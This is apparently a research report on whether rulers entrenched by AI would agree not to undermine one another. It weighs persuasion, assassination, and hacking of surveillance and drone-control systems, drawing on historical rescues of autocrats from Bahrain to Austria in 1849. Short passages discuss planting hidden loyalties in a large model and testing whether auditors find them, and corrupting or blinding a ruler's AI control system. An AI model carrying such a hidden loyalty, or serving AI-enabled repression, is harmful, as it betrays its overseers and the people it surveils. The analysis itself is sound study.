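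These results do not contradict Fearon. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had volunteered for online surveys. A foreign power would have to hold such conversations with millions of people, repeatedly, on networks that the ruler controls. He could block foreign chatbots and have his own chatbots talk to people every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those who build and control persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for, and in an entrenched ruler's country that would be the ruler.

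Even if a persuasion campaign changed people's opinions, surveillance and automated force would still stop them from acting on those opinions. The distrust that Fearon expects might help the ruler, since strangers have to trust one another to rise up together. Free societies may also attract people without a campaign, but those people would face the same obstacles.

Persuasion would be more dangerous to the ruler if a foreign power used it on the few people who run the control system, but none of the experiments tested this. Getting someone to view a policy more favorably, or to give away part of a bonus, is much easier than getting an engineer to commit treason under constant surveillance. Such an engineer would probably not be free to chat with strangers either.

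### Killing the ruler

An assassin needs to find a ruler only once, but that can be difficult. Israel and its allies searched for more than a year for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader behind the attacks of 7 October 2023, and tried to identify him by his walk. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the Israeli military called a chance encounter. A scarf covered his distinctive ears, and he went unrecognised in drone footage. Militants also avoid detection by using handwritten notes and old phone lines. A ruler who lived like this would be hard to find but would struggle to govern. Khamenei died at a meeting with his closest aides, and none of Iran's partners saved him.

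Killing a ruler doesn't necessarily remove his regime. Iran's regime has outlasted Khamenei and the scores of senior officials who, according to Scientific American, have died since. A ruler who kept sole control of his machines might leave a weaker regime behind, because his followers could fight over who should command the machines. A foreign power with a candidate ready could gain from such a fight, but it would be helping an insider's coup, and any insider strong enough to win might not stay grateful.

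A great power would also have to consider nuclear retaliation. Ukraine has used phone location data to help kill senior Russian officers in Moscow, but it was already at war with Russia. Killing the head of a nuclear power in peacetime would be far riskier, even if the killers hoped to stay anonymous, because his successors might retaliate against whoever they suspected.

### Which routes survive strong defences

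AI also helps the defender. Fearon expects that a state that became much better at breaking into networks would become similarly better at finding and closing the holes in its own. He thinks the net effect would be unclear if both sides had the same AI, but a side that had it alone might be able to protect its own systems and disable the other's, at least for a while. An entrenched ruler would be safest if his AI kept pace with his rivals', which is another reason he would fear a sudden gap.

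He could also build his own systems and isolate them. India banned Chinese cameras from 1 April 2026, a month after reports of the Tehran hack, and Russia tried to cut Putin's cameras off from the internet. But a nuclear command post is easier to isolate than a surveillance network that has to cover a whole country. Camera networks are also hard to secure, according to the Financial Times, because most combine many generations of equipment. An official from one of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, said of China's cameras that "there is always a way in." The official has an interest in saying so, but China's estimated 700 million cameras do give an intruder many possible points of entry.

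A ruler could probably protect the core of his system, including the models and the computers that command his drones, much better than the cameras and phones that feed it. Even an isolated core would need new chips, repairs and updates, each of which would give an enemy a chance to attack. Only a few countries could hope to make all the chips themselves. Mueller, writing about attacks on AI companies, warns that protecting most of a system may be of little use if the attacker can strike whichever part is left exposed.

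Against strong defences, mass persuasion looks like the weakest threat, and killing the ruler would be too dangerous for another great power in most circumstances. Foreigners could probably still learn a great deal from hacked cameras, but they would need someone inside to act on it. The most promising plot would combine a few insiders with a corrupted or blinded control system. It would resemble the coups in Svolik's data, but with fewer plotters and a more important foreign contribution. If such plots remained possible but rare, rulers would have a reason to want a non-interference pact, though they would struggle to tell whether anyone was breaking it because the plots would be well hidden.

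False alarms would make this worse. Fearon notes that when a system fails, its owner may not know whether a rival interfered or it broke on its own. He thinks this uncertainty could make states a little less willing to start wars, because they would trust their own weapons less. A ruler whose survival depended on software might instead treat every serious fault as an attack.

Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. A government could hire one team to plant hidden loyalties in a large model, and a second team, with full access to the model and its data, to look for them. If the second team nearly always succeeded, a ruler who built his own AI would have much less to fear. Similar trials could compare how quickly AI finds flaws in a well-defended network with how quickly the network's owners repair them. Human loyalty would be harder to test, because no laboratory could reproduce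 the rewards and dangers of betraying such a ruler.

The most relevant results would probably stay secret, because a state that found a way into a rival's control system would have strong reason to hide it, and the victim might never know. The Financial Times reported that a foreign intelligence service watched through the Iranian government's cameras across Tehran for years before Iran's leaders found out.

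## Whether free societies endanger dictatorships by their example

A free country might endanger an entrenched ruler without plotting against him. If life there is visibly better, his subjects may lose patience with him, and the officials around him may stop believing in what they do. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) about totalitarian regimes, meaning dictatorships that try to control every important part of life. He asked whether such regimes had been short-lived by nature or only by bad luck, and part of his answer was that they had always had freer rivals.

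### Why Caplan blames the elite

Caplan told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that free rivals hurt a totalitarian regime by giving its people something to compare their lives with, and by growing faster economically, which eventually gives them a military edge. But he thought the main problem in practice was the morale of the inner circle. In his view, the Soviet Union could have carried on if its leaders had not lost faith in their system, and they lost it largely because they could see another one doing better.

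In an extract he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a regime can't safely shield its leaders from this knowledge. A regime lasts only if each leader hands power to another believer. But a country that shuts out the rest of the world falls behind, so somebody has to study foreign science and deal with foreign governments, and future leaders are likely to be among those people.

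Caplan (2010) put the point more bluntly in a blog post, writing that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted communists such as Mikhail Gorbachev were not evil enough to keep power. He thought Stalin would have stayed in office by killing a few million people, starting with dissidents and working up to anyone who had visited the West. In an earlier post on Econlib (2009), he claimed that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have preserved Soviet communism forever. On this account, free countries make rulers less willing to use force. Automated force would not remove that reluctance, because someone must still give the order.

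Ilya Somin, a law professor, gives the public a larger role. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he wrote that free rivals have historically been the greatest threat to a totalitarian regime's survival. They may overthrow it, as they did in Nazi Germany, or their example may make its subjects discontented and prompt reforms that bring it down, as in the Soviet bloc. He also values free countries as places to flee to. In a later essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he added that democracy in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire the democratic wave in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. Somin cites Caplan, and both were arguing against world government, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

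### What the argument implies for a cartel

A non-interference pact can restrict what a state does, but it would not make a free state less prosperous or free. If Caplan is right, a pact among autocrats would leave one of the main threats to their regimes in place for as long as a free great power existed, even if that power broadcast no propaganda.

The rulers would be much safer if no free country remained. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that totalitarian rule over the whole Earth, by one regime or several, might last 1,000 or 10,000 years. 80,000 Hours also quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He has given no such estimate for several regimes existing side by side.

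Patient rulers might not need to attack the last free power. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of turning into a dictatorship. The chance that it would do so within a century is 63%, not 37% as Somin says, which is the chance that it would remain a democracy. If a free great power faced the same risk, waiting might be a reasonable strategy for an entrenched ruler. With two free great powers whose risks were independent, the chance that both would fail within the century would be 40%. Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure, and these calculations leave out democracies that fail and then recover.

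Small free countries might matter as much as great powers. East Germans compared themselves with West Germans, who spoke the same language and were often relatives. Taiwan offers a similar comparison for people in China, and South Korea for people in North Korea. A cartel that wanted to end such comparisons would have to bring these neighbours under control, and its members might quarrel over who controlled them.

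The cartel's members could also endanger one another by example. In 1968 Czechoslovakia's communist government relaxed censorship and promised a more humane socialism. East German and Polish leaders feared that the idea would spread, and that August the Soviet Union and several allies invaded. Czechoslovakia was neither a democracy nor unusually rich. If mild reform in one dictatorship can frighten the others, they have a reason to police how each member treats its own people, which a non-interference pact forbids.

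Somin mentions a peaceful parallel, the 15% minimum tax on multinational firms that more than a hundred governments have endorsed. It would limit how far countries can undercut one another to attract business. Rulers could in principle agree on a similar limit to how much freedom any of them allowed, but each would be tempted to loosen his own rules a little to attract talented people.

In George Orwell's *1984*, which Caplan cites as an inspiration, three totalitarian powers fight a permanent war that none can win, and the war gives each an excuse to keep its people from meeting foreigners. Caplan says in the podcast interview *Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI* that each power in the novel has closed itself off and none faces any serious risk of change. Hostility between great powers could therefore do more than friendship to keep people from comparing their rulers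 with foreign ones.

### Western television in East Germany

East Germany offers an unusually good test of how foreign media affect the public. Most East Germans could watch West German television at home, but geography kept the signal from the area around Dresden and a corner of the north-east. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in reception to separate the effect of watching from the tastes and politics that make people want to watch. Their data came from once-secret surveys of several thousand people that an East German youth-research institute ran in 1988 and 1989.

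Viewers of Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its regime. Kern and Hainmueller argue that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made a dull life more bearable. Exit visa applications support this finding, since they were more common where people could not receive the broadcasts. They are a useful check on the survey because respondents might not have been frank with a state institute.

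Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern (2015) then compared protests across East German counties during the 1989 revolution, allowing for the spread of unrest between counties. Protests were no more likely in counties that could receive West German television than in those that could not.

These are serious problems for the view that news from the free world makes people rebel, but they are weaker evidence against Caplan. People in Dresden already knew from Western radio, letters and visiting relatives that West Germans were richer. The studies measure what television added to that knowledge, so they can't show how East Germans would have felt if there had been no West Germany.

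### What people in China learn about life abroad

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the effect of outside information on about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a random group of them free software for getting around China's internet censorship and followed the students for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the software never used it, and very few of the others spent time on foreign news.

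Some students also received temporary encouragement, including quizzes with small rewards for answers they could find in foreign news. These students began to read it and kept reading after the rewards stopped. They became more pessimistic about China's economy and more critical of its government, and they changed some of their plans. But they told their roommates only a little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many more people gained access, because demand for the information was low and it spread slowly.

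Haifeng Huang studied the comparison that Caplan's argument depends on in two survey experiments in China, reported in *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society* (2015). Respondents who overestimated living conditions abroad thought worse of their own country and government. When Huang corrected some of these overestimates, opinions of China improved. He and Yao-Yuan Yeh later found that Chinese internet users who chose to read fairly positive foreign news articles about other countries came away thinking better of China, apparently because the reporting was less rosy than the stories that circulate there.

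*Triumphalism and the Inconvenient Truth*, a later paper by Huang, found that Chinese respondents had more recently made the opposite mistake, greatly overestimating how well the rest of the world regarded China. Telling them the real poll results lowered their opinion of China and its system of government. So accurate information can help or hurt a ruler, depending on what people believed before. The restive public Somin describes seems most likely where people underestimate life abroad and then learn the truth.

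All these experiments measured opinions, usually those of people who were online and better educated than average. None involved an attempt to remove a ruler, which would be even harder if the ruler were entrenched.

### The way out through Hungary

The example of the West did much more damage to East Germany when its citizens could go there. Hungary began dismantling its border fence with Austria in May 1989. On 19 August several hundred East Germans ran across during a picnic activists had organised at the border. On 11 September Hungary let the remaining East Germans through, and roughly 30,000 crossed by the end of the month. Others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague until East Germany let them leave by train. West Germany treated them as its own citizens as soon as they arrived.

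The departures soon contributed to protests by people who stayed. West German television did not reach Dresden, but trains carrying emigrants passed through in early October, and thousands of people gathered at the main station and fought with police. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces did not stop them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) compared East German counties and found that emigration encouraged protest up to a point, but protest was weaker where too many people left, presumably because the likely protesters had gone.

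The case is relevant to a cartel because East Germany, which had sealed its own western border almost completely for 28 years, depended on a fellow communist government to guard the other way out. A 1969 agreement required Hungary to stop East Germans from leaving for third countries without permission. Hungary suspended that obligation in September 1989, and the Soviet Union did not force it to comply.

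The Korean case shows what happens when a neighbouring dictatorship helps keep people in. South Korea also gives citizenship to people who flee the North, but most must first escape through China, which sends back those it catches. Only about 34,000 have reached the South since the 1990s. *Saving Socialism* (July 2026), an article on what North Korea learned from the Soviet collapse, linked the regime's survival to hereditary succession and severe limits on outside information. Both could explain its survival, but the closed escape route is at least as plausible an explanation. All of these regimes were less secure than a ruler entrenched by AI would be, though East Germany's police state was formidable by the standards of its time.

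### Whether leaders lose their belief

None of the studies so far tests Caplan's main claim, which is about leaders. The best evidence for it is Gorbachev's experience. He travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and wrote in his memoirs that the visits shook his confidence in the Soviet system's superiority and made him ask why his own people lived worse.

But his doubts also had sources at home. According to The Nation's *Mikhail Gorbachev's New Thinking*, he already knew far more than his fellow students in Moscow about the devastation caused by Stalin's collectivisation of farms. As he rose through the Party, he saw that the system wasn't working but thought it could be fixed. He sounds more like a believer who misjudged his reforms than a man who had given up. The historian Chris Miller argues that Gorbachev understood what Deng Xiaoping was achieving in China but couldn't copy it because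 powerful lobbies in Soviet industry, farming and the military blocked him. If so, one of the examples that mattered most came from another communist dictatorship.

East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, is a difficult case for Caplan's argument. He ruled next door to West Germany, the richest comparison any communist leader faced, and made an official visit there in 1987, but he still rejected reform until his colleagues removed him in October 1989. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and Syria's Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London, but neither became a liberal.

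Studies with larger samples give the theory more support. Thomas Gift and Daniel Krcmaric found in *Who Democratizes?* (2017) that autocracies were more likely to move towards democracy under leaders who had studied in the West. Antonio Spilimbergo (2009) found that sending students abroad was associated with later democracy at home only if the students had studied in democracies. Families that send their children to Western universities may already be more liberal than others, so the education itself may explain only part of this. Studying abroad can also have the opposite effect. Yingjie Fan, Jennifer Pan and colleagues found that Chinese students in the United States became more supportive of authoritarian rule at home after they read racist comments about Chinese people.

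Chen and Yang's experiment may be the most useful evidence here too, because students at good Beijing universities are much closer to China's future elite than the average citizen is. Outside information changed the students' minds once they looked at it. Most of them didn't look at it, but officials who deal with foreign countries have to.

### What AI would change

AI would make it easier to keep ordinary people ignorant. If as few people try to get past the censors as Chen and Yang found, software could identify and watch them. AI translation could let a farmer who speaks only Chinese read any foreign newspaper, but a ruler who controlled the model could have it soften or omit passages. Huang's findings suggest that the ruler would not always need to alter the translation.

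Cameras and face recognition would help a ruler guard his own borders, but they would have done little for East Germany in September 1989, when citizens already on holiday in Hungary left for the West. A ruler could ban all foreign travel, which would do some harm to trade and science, or persuade other governments to send people back. The threat of a free society's example gives rulers few practical reasons to cooperate, but stopping such escapes is one of them, and it requires help from the countries along the route.

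AI could have its largest effect on Caplan's dilemma. A closed country falls behind because its people can't learn from others. If AI systems did most of its research, a ruler could let those systems read foreign journals and keep his heirs at home. AI might also make a closed country rich enough that life abroad no longer looked much better. Caplan regards totalitarian regimes as uncreative, and it is unknown whether AI would change that. If it did, a closed country would no longer look worse than free ones or need to expose its people to them.

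AI could replace many of the officials who might stop believing in the regime. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could refer hard decisions to a fresh copy of an AI with the original values, or ask many slightly different copies and follow the majority. A very cautious institution could also forbid any reasoning likely to change its values.

That would leave the ruler and his heir. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that better lie detection could help a regime keep out anyone who is not a true believer. But it might not have kept out Gorbachev, who appears to have been a sincere believer when he took office. A test would need to predict how a believer will react to evidence of failure, which is much harder than finding out what he believes today. Entrenchment would also make a ruler's change of mind matter more. Soviet hardliners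 tried to depose Gorbachev in August 1991, but nobody could easily stop an entrenched ruler who decided to dismantle his system.

For most rulers, this is a danger to the regime after their death. A ruler who cares only about his own lifetime has little reason to seek protection against a successor's doubts, so Caplan's argument bears more on how long a dictatorship might last than on whether its ruler would join a cartel. Rulers who want a dynasty or an ideology to outlive them would worry more.

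### Evidence that could decide it

Researchers could test the claim about elites with existing records. They could check whether members of the Soviet Central Committee in the 1980s who had travelled to the West backed reform more often than colleagues of the same age and rank who had not. The Party chose whom to trust with travel, so the best comparison would be between people whose jobs happened to send them abroad and people whose jobs did not. If the travellers were no more likely to back reform, that would be evidence against Caplan's mechanism.

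The students in Chen and Yang's study are now around 30, and some have probably joined the Party or the civil service. A follow-up could test whether those who read foreign news in 2016 still think differently, and whether they were less likely to choose an official career or to be promoted in one. It would also show whether the system filters out doubters before they reach power. Caplan's account of Gorbachev depends on the Soviet system having failed to do this.

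Researchers cannot observe a world without free countries, but the nearest case may be Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who cut off nearly all contact with foreigners in the 1630s and stayed in power for more than two centuries. Their rule collapsed in 1868, fifteen years after an American fleet arrived. However, the shoguns were not totalitarian, and the fleet exposed their military weakness, so the case fits Caplan's point about armed competition better than his point about belief.

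## When autocrats have rescued other autocrats, from Bahrain in 2011 onward

A ruler whose defences failed would need quick, active help from his fellow rulers to stay in power, not just their restraint. No ruler entrenched by AI has ever had to ask for such help, but ordinary autocrats have. Since 2011, other autocrats have sent troops or money to save several of them while letting others fall.

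### Bahrain, 2011

Bahrain is a small island kingdom where a Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population. On 14 February 2011, three days after crowds forced out Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, Bahrainis began protesting for a greater say in government. They soon occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama.

The neighbouring monarchies offered money before sending forces. On 10 March 2011 the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies that includes Bahrain, pledged $10 billion each to Bahrain and Oman over ten years, according to the Saudi Embassy's *GCC Provides $20 Billion in Support for Bahrain and Oman* (2011). Four days later about 1,000 troops arrived in Bahrain with dozens of military vehicles, PBS reported, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) sent 500 police. Bahrain's government had invited the forces against American advice. A White House spokesman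 told PBS that Bahrain's problems had no military solution.

Within days Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout with bulldozers and tore down its monument. The Gulf troops seem to have done little of this. An inquiry ordered by the king concluded that his government had used excessive force but found no evidence of abuses by Gulf troops, according to *Bahrain Rights Report Finds Government Used Excessive Force* (2011). They probably helped the king mainly by freeing his own forces for the crackdown and convincing waverers that richer monarchies would not let him fall.

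The government had justified the foreign troops by saying that "external forces" were threatening Bahrain, and tried to blame Iran. ADHRB (2014), a group that campaigns for human rights in Bahrain, points out that the king's own inquiry found no Iranian involvement. A cartel that promised help only against foreign subversion would receive many such claims, because any ruler facing a revolt could blame a foreign government.

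Most of the force left in early July 2011, but Gulf states kept funding Bahrain. In October 2018 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait pledged it another $10 billion (Mogielnicki 2018, Middle East Institute). Qatar had contributed to the 2011 package, but by 2018 Bahrain was helping Saudi Arabia and the UAE blockade Qatar.

### Why the Gulf monarchies did not rescue everyone

The same Gulf governments opposed other autocrats during the Arab Spring, easing Yemen's president out of office, supporting the intervention against Qaddafi in Libya and turning against Bashar al-Assad in Syria. *The limits of authoritarian solidarity* (Odinius and Kuntz, 2015) attributes the difference to how similar Gulf rulers thought each country was to their own. In this theory, a government considers similarity first, because it suggests whether a revolt could spread. If the other country seems similar enough, supporting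 its ruler becomes the only acceptable choice. Otherwise, the government also weighs its other interests, which may favour the rebels.

Kuntz and Odinius (2015), in *Dictators don't necessarily favour cooperation with other authoritarian regimes over democracies*, describe two similarities that made Gulf rulers more willing to help other regimes. The first was monarchy. Gulf rulers feared the fall of another monarchy, so they gave money to poorer ones and invited Jordan and Morocco to join the Gulf Cooperation Council. The second was having the same social groups. Gulf rulers feared revolts abroad by groups that also lived in their own countries, and Saudi Arabia, which has a Shia minority just across a causeway from Bahrain, showed the most solidarity. Uprisings in republics frightened them less, so they could back rebels they liked and win approval for denouncing massacres.

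The theory rests on one group of wealthy monarchies in one crisis. Other explanations fit some of the same facts, since Bahrain is next door to Saudi Arabia and Assad was an ally of Iran, the Gulf monarchies' main rival. Egypt also fits the theory poorly. After its army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait promised the new rulers $12 billion, even though Egypt is a republic. Odinius and Kuntz could answer that Morsi's movement, the Muslim Brotherhood, also had followers in the Gulf.

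If the Gulf monarchs intervened in Bahrain because they feared that revolt would spread, rulers entrenched by AI would have less reason to rescue one another, since they would have little to fear from revolt. They might still worry about weaknesses they shared. If a foreign intelligence service learned to take over one ruler's police drones, every other ruler who used the same software would care whether he survived.

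### Syria, rescued in 2015 and lost in 2024

Russia's rescue of Assad was a much larger operation. By the summer of 2015, after four years of civil war, rebels held the north-western city of Idlib, and Assad admitted in a speech that his army was short of men and had given up some areas to hold others. He asked Russia for help, and Russian aircraft began bombing on 30 September. Russia sent a few dozen planes and helicopters and about 4,000 personnel. Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement it backs, provided many of the ground troops.

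The government and its allies took until December 2016 to recapture Aleppo, Syria's largest city before the war. Putin put the cost of the first five and a half months of Russia's intervention at 33 billion roubles, or a little under $500 million, which a great power can easily afford. Russia admitted to only a little over 100 military deaths in the first few years, although Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, probably lost more. Iran spent far more than Russia, with a member of its parliament saying in 2020 that it had spent $20–30 billion. Russia got a 49-year lease on the naval base at Tartus and an air base near Latakia.

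Assad stayed in power for nine more years. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from Idlib. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow. Russia's best forces were fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had just badly weakened Hezbollah. Russian planes bombed the rebels, but the Syrian army hardly fought. Putin later said that 350 rebels had entered Aleppo and that 30,000 government and pro-Iranian troops had left without a battle. He also said that Iran, which had once wanted Russian help to bring fighters into Syria, now asked Russia to fly 4,000 of them out. He had an interest in blaming others, but the speed of the collapse supports his account.

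Russia then tried to keep its bases in Syria. In October 2025 Putin received the country's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, whose fighters Russian planes had bombed for years. The case suggests that a guarantor fighting elsewhere may have little to spare, so a ruler's enemies have good reason to attack at such a time.

### Belarus, Kazakhstan and Putin's own crisis

In August 2020 Russia helped keep Lukashenko in power without sending troops. Belarus's election commission had announced that he had won about 80% of the vote, and the largest protests in the country's history followed. Lukashenko telephoned Putin within a week. On 27 August Putin said on television that, at Lukashenko's request, he had formed a reserve of Russian police who would cross the border if the protests got out of control. Staff from the Russian state broadcaster RT filled in for striking television workers, and in September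 Putin promised a loan of $1.5 billion.

The Belarusian police detained more than 30,000 people, and the protests faded over the winter. Officers may have concluded from Putin's promise that changing sides was pointless, since Russia would reverse any success the protesters had. But few officers had changed sides before Putin made it, so Lukashenko might have survived anyway. In return for the help, Lukashenko let Russian troops invade Ukraine from Belarus in February 2022.

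Protests over fuel prices began in Kazakhstan on 2 January 2022, and by 5 January crowds had stormed the city hall in Almaty, the largest city, and taken over its airport. That evening President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for troops from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance of six former Soviet states. The first troops landed the next day, and about 2,500 came in all, most of them Russian. They guarded airports, power stations and government buildings while Kazakh forces, who had orders to fire without warning, did the shooting. The official death toll was 238. The foreign troops had all left by 19 January.

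Tokayev blamed 20,000 foreign-trained "terrorists" but never produced convincing evidence of them. The alliance's treaty covers aggression against its members, so the claim helped justify the intervention, much as talk of Iran had in Bahrain. Tokayev was also in a power struggle within the leadership. During the crisis he took the chair of the security council from his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, and arrested the domestic intelligence chief, Karim Massimov, whom a court later convicted of treason. Chin says that much of a country's military waits during a coup to see who is winning, and the arrival of Russian paratroopers would have made it fairly clear that Tokayev was.

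Eighteen months later Putin needed support himself. On 24 June 2023 Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, seized the headquarters of Russia's southern command in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. His men shot down several military aircraft on the way. Putin telephoned Tokayev, who called the mutiny an internal affair of Russia. China's foreign ministry used the same phrase the next day and added that China supported Russia in maintaining stability. Lukashenko did more, helping to negotiate the deal under which the column turned back.

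Putin apparently didn't ask Tokayev for troops, and Kazakhstan could not have offered many, so Tokayev broke no promise. But the episode shows how little loyalty one rescue secures. Although Tokayev was deeply indebted to Putin, he publicly treated the danger to Putin's rule as somebody else's business. In the repeated game, each ruler could return the same kind of help, but a small state can seldom do that for a great power.

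### Rulers whom Russia let fall

Russia had turned down earlier opportunities to rescue other autocrats. In April 2010 crowds drove out Kyrgyzstan's president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, after his police shot dozens of protesters. He had angered Moscow by keeping an American air base open after Russia promised him generous aid. Russian television had been attacking his family's corruption, and Russia had raised the price of its fuel exports to Kyrgyzstan a week before he fell. Putin spoke by telephone with the new leader, Roza Otunbayeva, within a day or so. Bakiyev found refuge in Belarus.

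In June 2010 fighting broke out between Kyrgyz and Uzbeks in southern Kyrgyzstan, killing more than 400 people. Otunbayeva asked for Russian troops, but Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, declined on the ground that this was an internal conflict. The Russian-led alliance changed its rules that December so that it could respond to crises inside member states, but it sent no such mission until the one to Kazakhstan.

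Armenia's leader, Serzh Sargsyan, lost power in 2018 even though his country was a Russian ally and hosted a Russian army base. At the end of his ten years as president, he had become prime minister, an office that had just gained most of the president's powers. Crowds led by an opposition politician, Nikol Pashinyan, forced him to resign on 23 April. The Kremlin called it Armenia's internal affair. Pashinyan had promised to stay in the alliance, and in January 2022, as its chairman that year, he announced the mission to Kazakhstan.

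Russia appears to care more about whether the next government will stay friendly than about whether it is an autocracy. Belarus doesn't fit this pattern well, because the opposition there also promised good relations with Moscow. Putin may have feared the example of a successful revolt in a country so like his own, which would fit Odinius and Kuntz's argument. In Armenia, letting Sargsyan go did Russia little harm at first. But after Azerbaijan attacked Armenian territory and the alliance did not come to Armenia's aid, Pashinyan froze its participation in 2024.

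### Maduro and Khamenei

Russia and China did not save either of the two friendly rulers removed by foreign force in 2026. American troops seized Maduro in a night raid on Caracas on 3 January and flew him to New York. China immediately condemned the "blatant use of force against a sovereign state" and made a similar statement at the United Nations two days later, according to ChinaFile's *How Will China Respond to Maduro’s Capture?* (2026). Russia called the raid an act of armed aggression and asked for a Security Council meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *How did Russia and China react to US attacks on Venezuela*. Its foreign minister, Lavrov, was still condemning the raid in October, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Maduro's Kidnapping Unprecedented Western Gamble* (2026).

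Cuba had provided Maduro with bodyguards and security advisers for years, and its government announced that 32 Cubans had died in the raid.

Iran had a stronger claim to Russian help, because the two had signed a strategic partnership treaty in January 2025, but the treaty has no mutual defence clause. Andrey Kortunov, a Russian foreign-policy analyst quoted in NDTV's *Why China, Russia Have Not Joined War With Iran*, said that each side had agreed only to abstain from hostile actions if the other was in a conflict. In this report's terms, that is closer to a non-interference pact than to a guarantee. Kortunov thought Russia was giving priority to American mediation in the Ukraine war. The Kremlin said that Iran had not asked for help. Some of Kortunov's contacts in Tehran had expected more than diplomacy, according to Dnevnik.hr's *Zašto se Rusija i Kina, dva moćna saveznika Irana*.

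China also had much to lose by helping Iran. Xi was about to meet Trump, and China also buys oil from Iran's Arab neighbours. Jodie Wen, a researcher at Tsinghua University also quoted by NDTV, doubted that her government would send weapons, because it always keeps out of other countries' affairs. Chinese leaders usually invoke non-interference against foreign critics, but it also gives them a respectable reason to refuse to help a friendly government. Amin (2026), in *Is Iran On Its Own?*, cites the British think tank Chatham House as saying that China gave Iran no material help after the 2025 strikes either.

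Iran's regime survived without a rescue and kept fighting until Washington and Tehran agreed to halt the war in June, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). Shaiovich (2026) reports in *Khamenei funeral draws terror chiefs, Russia and China as Israel watches* that Russian and Chinese representatives attended Khamenei's delayed funeral in July.

Defending Maduro or Khamenei would have meant fighting American forces, so these two cases are weaker evidence about whether autocrats would help each other against subversion than about whether they would do so in war. Helping a ruler find plotters in his own army is much less risky, and Russia or China could have done so without announcing it.

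### What patrons do before the trouble starts

All the successful rescues came after a revolt had begun. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), by the political scientist Adam Casey, instead examines support over many years from a patron, a stronger state that props up a ruler. It covers autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France was not associated with a regime's survival. Only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse.

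Casey explained the difference in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024). American advisers tried to build professional, independent armies, and some of those armies became strong enough to overthrow the rulers they served. In November 1960, American-trained paratroopers nearly ousted South Vietnam's president, Ngô Đình Diệm. He telephoned the American embassy, which did not give him the clear support he expected. A paramilitary force he had built as a counterweight to the army held off the plotters until loyal troops arrived. Three years later another coup removed him, this time with American support.

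The Soviet Union taught its clients to control their armies the way it controlled its own. It placed a political commissar and a secret police officer beside each commander. The commissar was a Party member who, in the early years, had to countersign orders, and the police officer looked for disloyalty. Casey found that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime.

Officers hate this system, so a ruler who tries to impose it may provoke the coup he fears. Casey's example is Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, whose army removed him in 1966. Qaddafi succeeded, surviving a coup attempt in 1975 and tightening his control after each later plot until his army could not get ammunition without permission from military intelligence. Rulers who don't want to take that risk need either a revolution of their own, which lets them build an army from scratch, or a patron who installs the system for them.

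One objection is that the Soviet Union backed many revolutionary regimes, which tend to last whoever supports them. Casey accepts the overlap but argues that Soviet control also produced loyal armies in countries without a home-grown revolution. Soviet advisers could not, however, make the Afghan army fight well, and commissars could not protect governments from mass protests. In 1989 communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months, once people realised that Soviet troops would not defend the regimes.

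Insiders removed most of the leaders in Svolik's data, so Casey's work is relevant to what rulers could offer one another. A coup can be over in a night, and even in Kazakhstan, the fastest of the rescues, foreign troops took about a day to arrive. A guarantee against insiders therefore has to be in place beforehand. The Soviet version put foreign-trained secret police among the ruler's own officers. A weak client may accept this, but the ruler of a great power would be giving a rival an excellent position from which to plan a coup.

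An entrenched ruler may not need this help. Software that tracks every general could do the commissar's job without any foreigners, and officers would find it harder to resist than a commissar at the next desk. The ruler would then already have the most valuable thing Moscow gave its clients.

### Russia's rescue of Austria in 1849

In every rescue since 2011, the rescuer was far stronger or richer than the state whose ruler it saved. It also had something nearby to protect, such as a border, a base or a minority that might revolt. Apart from Iran in Syria, each rescuer used only a modest share of its resources. No state in this period promised to protect the ruler of an equally powerful one.

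In the nineteenth century, one autocratic great power rescued another. At Münchengrätz in 1833 the emperors of Russia and Austria agreed to help each other against revolt, and Prussia soon joined them. In the spring of 1849 a Hungarian army drove the Austrians out of most of Hungary, and Austria's young emperor, Franz Joseph, appealed to Nicholas I of Russia. Nicholas sent about 190,000 men that summer. The main Hungarian army surrendered to the Russians on 13 August. Fewer than 1,000 Russians died in battle, but cholera killed more than 10,000.

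Nicholas feared that the revolt would spread, because Polish generals held high commands in the Hungarian army and he ruled much of Poland, where his troops had crushed a rising in 1831. Odinius and Kuntz found this kind of similarity among the Gulf monarchies. Nicholas also wanted a strong, conservative Austria between Russia and the rest of Europe.

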